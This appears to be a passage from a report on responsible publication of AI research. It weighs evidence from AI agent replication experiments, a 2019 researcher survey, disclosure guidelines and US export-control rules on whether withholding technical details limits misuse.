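For one coefficient in an equation that describes fluid flow, the three attempts had errors of 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%, all within the 10% threshold. The papers often omit the random seeds (starting values for a program's random choices) or the exact training samples, so two correct programs can produce different numbers. Requiring an exact match would have rejected attempts that had recovered the equation well enough to use.

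These results are far better than RECLAIM's, but Hans and Bilionis selected only four papers. Bilionis had co-written one, although it contributed none of the 39 numbers. The other three date from 2016 and 2017, and GPT-5.4 had probably seen public implementations of their methods during training. The agent could also use a university computing cluster. The study is good evidence that an agent can rebuild an established method without being given the authors' code, but weaker evidence that it can do so for a method nobody else has implemented.

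Partial success is also common outside machine learning. *PaperBenchX* (2026) describes 93 tasks based on papers in fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics. The agents received the paper, a statement of what to reproduce and the specialised software, but not a worked solution. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the marks on average, but passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks (14%).

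A reviewer can't tell from such scores how many of the other 80 attempts produced something useful. A simulated antenna that scores 80% might be good enough to build, or it might be the wrong antenna. To judge the danger of a partial replication, someone would have to test whether the result does what a misuser wants.

### Working from a research question

The agents in all these experiments knew which method to build because the paper described it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents that were given only the research question. They worked with the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers, each of which had taken months of work. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data.

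Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central research question, but not the paper or its findings. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full web access. The original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave its work on one question a 2 and on the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents had managed the engineering. They set up processors, fixed broken software and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help, apart from a repair to the program that ran them. Their first ideas were reasonable, and both sets of authors said the ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, got poor results and gave up on them too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished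 with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their own reviews kept recommending rejection.

In these two cases, the agents found it harder to choose an approach and give it a fair trial than to build things. A published concept makes both easier, partly because an agent that knows that an approach can work has reason to persist with it. The finding therefore somewhat supports the reconstruction claim, at least for agents that are already good engineers.

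The support is limited because the reviewers were judging whether the work deserved publication, and a misuser doesn't need originality or clear writing. Kirgis and colleagues also studied only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions. Some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study's design and their reading of the results.

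To check whether a weak model or poor tools had caused the failures, the team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software. That agent made many of the same mistakes, although it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

The comparison with the replication experiments is also indirect, because they used different papers and mostly different agents. A direct test would give the same agents the same problem, with some receiving only the question, some a one-paragraph statement of the idea that worked, and some the full paper with or without its code. The difference between the first two groups would measure the value of the idea, and the differences among the others the value of the details.

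## Researchers' views and publication guidance

No one has directly tested how much an idea is worth without its details, so reviewers have to rely on judgment, custom and written guidance. The best evidence about custom is a seven-year-old survey.

### The 2021 survey

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. In September and October 2019, 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of their questionnaire. Compared with a sample of those who did not reply, respondents were more likely to be academics or PhD students and were less widely cited.

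One question began, "What is your view toward publicly sharing the following aspects of research". Each respondent saw three aspects, chosen at random from seven, and rated each on a six-point scale from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"). A 3 meant that researchers are encouraged to share, and a 4 meant that they need a very strong reason not to.

| Aspect of the research | Mean answer | Respondents |
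|---|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 | 172 |
| Results | 4.63 | 174 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 | 161 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 | 153 |
| Code | 3.74 | 143 |
| Training data | 3.54 | 173 |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 143 |

The share who chose "must be shared every time" was 84% for the high-level description, 22% for the trained model, and in between for the other five aspects.

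Respondents felt more strongly about sharing ideas than about sharing code, data or weights, but they rated a detailed description of methods almost as highly as a general one. A reviewer who cuts details from a methods section is removing what most respondents thought authors should nearly always publish.

These answers measure opinion about good scientific practice and are not evidence of hazard. The question did not mention misuse, so respondents could have given a low answer because they thought trained models were dangerous, because their employer owned the models, or because the files were too large to host. Even if every respondent had been thinking of misuse, experts in machine learning may know little about how criminals work.

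Zhang and colleagues' survey has no obvious follow-up. Respondents answered it while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, and authors at leading conferences have since become much more likely to release code and data. A new survey might well find stronger support for sharing code.

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether institutions should hold a serious discussion of at least an hour before publishing work that might do harm. The discussion had to be able to change what the team published, for example by leaving parts out. Of respondents, 59% agreed and 33% disagreed. Those who knew more about AI safety, or wanted it to have higher priority, supported such reviews more strongly. They were not significantly less keen on sharing research, so they apparently saw no conflict between sharing work and reviewing it first.

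### Guidance for authors and reviewers

Ovadya and Whittlestone divide the decision to publish into three choices: what to release, when, and to whom. Deciding which lines to delete addresses only the first. A team can also set a release date, reassess the risk every two months, or wait for an event such as another group publishing the same technique. It can release the material to everyone, consider requests one at a time, or give access to people who have passed an audit.

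They also describe what must happen before a capability does lasting harm. Misusers must learn of it, believe it would help them, be able to use it, and get good enough results to continue. Withholding details mainly makes the capability harder to use, and difficulty of copying is only one obstacle to using it. For example, a gang that already runs telephone scams can add a cloned voice much more easily than a gang starting from nothing.

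Measures against one hazard can make another worse. If researchers keep quiet about voice cloning, fewer fraudsters will think of it, but telephone companies will also have less reason to make caller numbers harder to fake.

Ovadya and Whittlestone give one example that favours withholding code. The developers of Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in a video in real time, did not share their code, and by 2019 the technique had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product. Ovadya and Whittlestone think the lack of a product made harmful use vastly less likely, partly because engineers who could build one were in demand elsewhere. This is only one case, and AI systems that write code have since made such engineers less necessary.

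The most detailed recommendations for the field came from the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six, two for each of three audiences:

- Individual researchers should report more in their papers, including likely consequences and the computing power used, and should make discussion of consequences a normal part of research.
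- Research leaders should review those consequences earlier and commend people who point out risks.
- Conferences and journals should assess how seriously authors have considered consequences, and should set up a separate process for judging the risks themselves.

The separate process would apply to papers that are good enough to accept but pose a significant risk. Reviewers from several disciplines could redact parts of a paper, stage its release or restrict the code to vetted people. According to a footnote, researchers need to warn of weaknesses without giving malicious users an easy means of attack. Some safety-testing papers likewise describe a weakness but withhold working prompts.

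That footnote comes close to the recipe claim. But Partnership on AI also recognises that an author's discussion of possible misuse could become a "roadmap" for malicious readers, and suggests showing it to reviewers but cutting parts of it from the published paper. The published paper would then omit an idea but keep the technical details.

Lewis and colleagues instead advise choosing the form of disclosure that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones, regardless of which part of the paper this affects. As options between full publication and secrecy, they suggest checking who receives the information, not drawing attention to possible misuses, or writing in jargon that professionals understand easily. They acknowledge that such measures have drawbacks and may become less effective as scientific literature becomes more accessible. Jargon in particular offers little protection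 when anyone can ask a language model to explain it.

More recent biosecurity guidance again proposes withholding details. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) is a working paper, not yet peer-reviewed, from the research organisation RAND. Under its framework, researchers score the probability and impact of misuse on a five-by-five grid. Low-risk projects can proceed without restriction. High-risk projects may continue with limits on publishing sensitive details such as methods or data, and those with the most extreme risk may have to stop.

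### A legal line between principles and technical data

American arms-export law makes a similar distinction. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations control military goods and the "technical data" about them. As of August 2026, the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, defined technical data as information required for the "design, development, production, manufacture, assembly, operation, repair, testing, maintenance, or modification" of defence articles. The definition includes "blueprints, drawings, photographs, plans, instructions, or documentation", as well as software directly related to defence articles.

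The definition excludes "general scientific, mathematical, or engineering principles commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities", along with information in the public domain. According to CustomsMobile's reproduction of the regulations, it also excludes general system descriptions and basic marketing information about what an article is for.

This rule may restrict new ideas as well as recipes, because it exempts principles that colleges commonly teach, and no college yet teaches the new idea in a research paper. A new idea would need some other exemption, perhaps as a general description. The rule also sorts information by type and availability, not by how much harm a particular item could do.

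The Research Foundation for SUNY's *Export Control Exclusions and Exceptions* explains that the US State Department's export-control exemption for teaching depends on the subject matter, while the Commerce Department's depends on the venue. Under the Commerce rule, a lecturer can explain something freely in a course listed in the catalogue, but may lose the exemption by giving the same information to a foreign national outside class.

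Withholding details can even complicate a team's legal position. The University of Mississippi warns that university research stops counting as "fundamental research", which export rules treat more leniently, if the researchers accept certain restrictions on publication. A team whose work is close to an export-controlled technology should probably consult a lawyer before agreeing to a reviewer's redactions.

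### One paper under five tests

Suppose a team has written a program that estimates the number of sweets in a jar from one photograph, to within 2%. Its idea is to work out how tightly the sweets are packed from the gaps visible against the glass. Shops could use the program to count stock, but visitors to a village fête could use it to win the guess-the-sweets competition. The organisers could defeat it by hiding a cardboard tube in the middle of the jar. The idea took years to find, but any programmer who knew it could build the program in a weekend.

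On RAND's grid, cheating is very likely but its impact is tiny, so the team can probably publish everything. The other tests matter only if fêtes are worth protecting from cheating.

Using Ovadya and Whittlestone's options, the team might publish the paper at once, give shops the code on request and delay the phone app until the fête season ends. A reviewer who followed Partnership on AI's guidance might also publish the idea and restrict the code and the app to vetted shops. But the paper would have to report how much computing the team used. If the team used a laptop for one afternoon, the reviewer would learn that restricting the code achieves very little.

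Lewis and colleagues' advice leads to a stricter answer. Organisers only need to know that people can now work out the number from a photograph, so that they can hide the tube. The packing idea is the missing piece that cheats would find hardest to get. The team should therefore announce the result widely and share the idea privately with companies that make stock-counting software. If the idea were obvious and most cheats couldn't program, the same advice would favour publishing the idea and withholding the app.

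A reviewer could use the export rule's categories for the sweets example, although the rule itself doesn't apply to sweets. The ordinary geometry of packing would be uncontrolled because students learn it, while the code would be controlled. The new idea of working out the packing from what is visible through the glass would be hard to classify.

| Test | Bare result | Packing idea | Code | App |
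|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's grid | publish | publish | publish | publish |
| Ovadya and Whittlestone (one option) | publish | publish | on request | after the season |
| Partnership on AI | publish | publish | vetted shops | vetted shops |
| Lewis and colleagues | publish | share privately | share privately | share privately |
| Export rule, by analogy | free | unclear | controlled | controlled |

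The tests lead to the same decision about announcing the result and differ most about publishing the idea. A reviewer who applied only one test might not notice that the decision depended on which test they chose.

### Objections to partial redaction

Withheld details make a paper harder to check. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) advises researchers to share the scripts that run their experiments, partly so that others can repeat the work. It adds that people take more care over code they know they will share. Code may be of little use on its own, however. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) notes that shared code helps people reproduce results when the datasets, the preparation code and the best hyperparameters are also available. If a reviewer removes only the hyperparameters, honest readers may be unable to confirm the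 result, while a determined misuser can search for new ones.

Supporters of redaction can reply that checking does not require publication. Researchers can give the full material to a few independent experts, or place it with an outside body, as the protein-design team did with its tiers. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing about biology on the Effective Altruism Forum, argue that telling one key researcher can sometimes secure almost all the benefit of sharing an idea. Private checking should also preserve the incentive to write careful code, as long as someone actually runs it. It is less likely to catch errors that only a stranger with an unusual dataset would find.

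Reviewers may also misjudge what is obvious to specialists. They might delete a setting that every specialist would try first, or leave in a passing remark that supplies the one missing step. Reading a paper on its own can't always prevent such mistakes, because two papers that each seem harmless can be dangerous together. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this a "composition problem".

Partnership on AI proposes a database of experts from AI and other fields to help reviewers with such judgments, though it acknowledges that peer review is already short of reviewers. Journals could also ask a specialist, or an AI agent, to rebuild the result from the redacted version. Rebuilding it within a week would show that the redaction was weak, but a failed attempt would tell the journal less, because someone else might try harder.

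The fact that specialists find a detail obvious is also not enough reason to publish it if the likely misusers are unskilled, so the reviewer needs to know what is obvious to those misusers.

Finally, a visible gap can attract attention, as the dispute over the bird flu papers did, and it shows readers roughly where the missing passage belongs. Publicity about a danger can also attract attention, even when nothing is redacted. Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own programme.

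Authors can avoid much of this by deciding what to omit before they submit or present the work. The paper can then read as complete, without black bars or a dramatic warning. Authors can still tell honest readers what is missing by stating plainly that the code is available to qualified researchers on request. This would attract little notice in a field where many authors already restrict data for privacy or commercial reasons.
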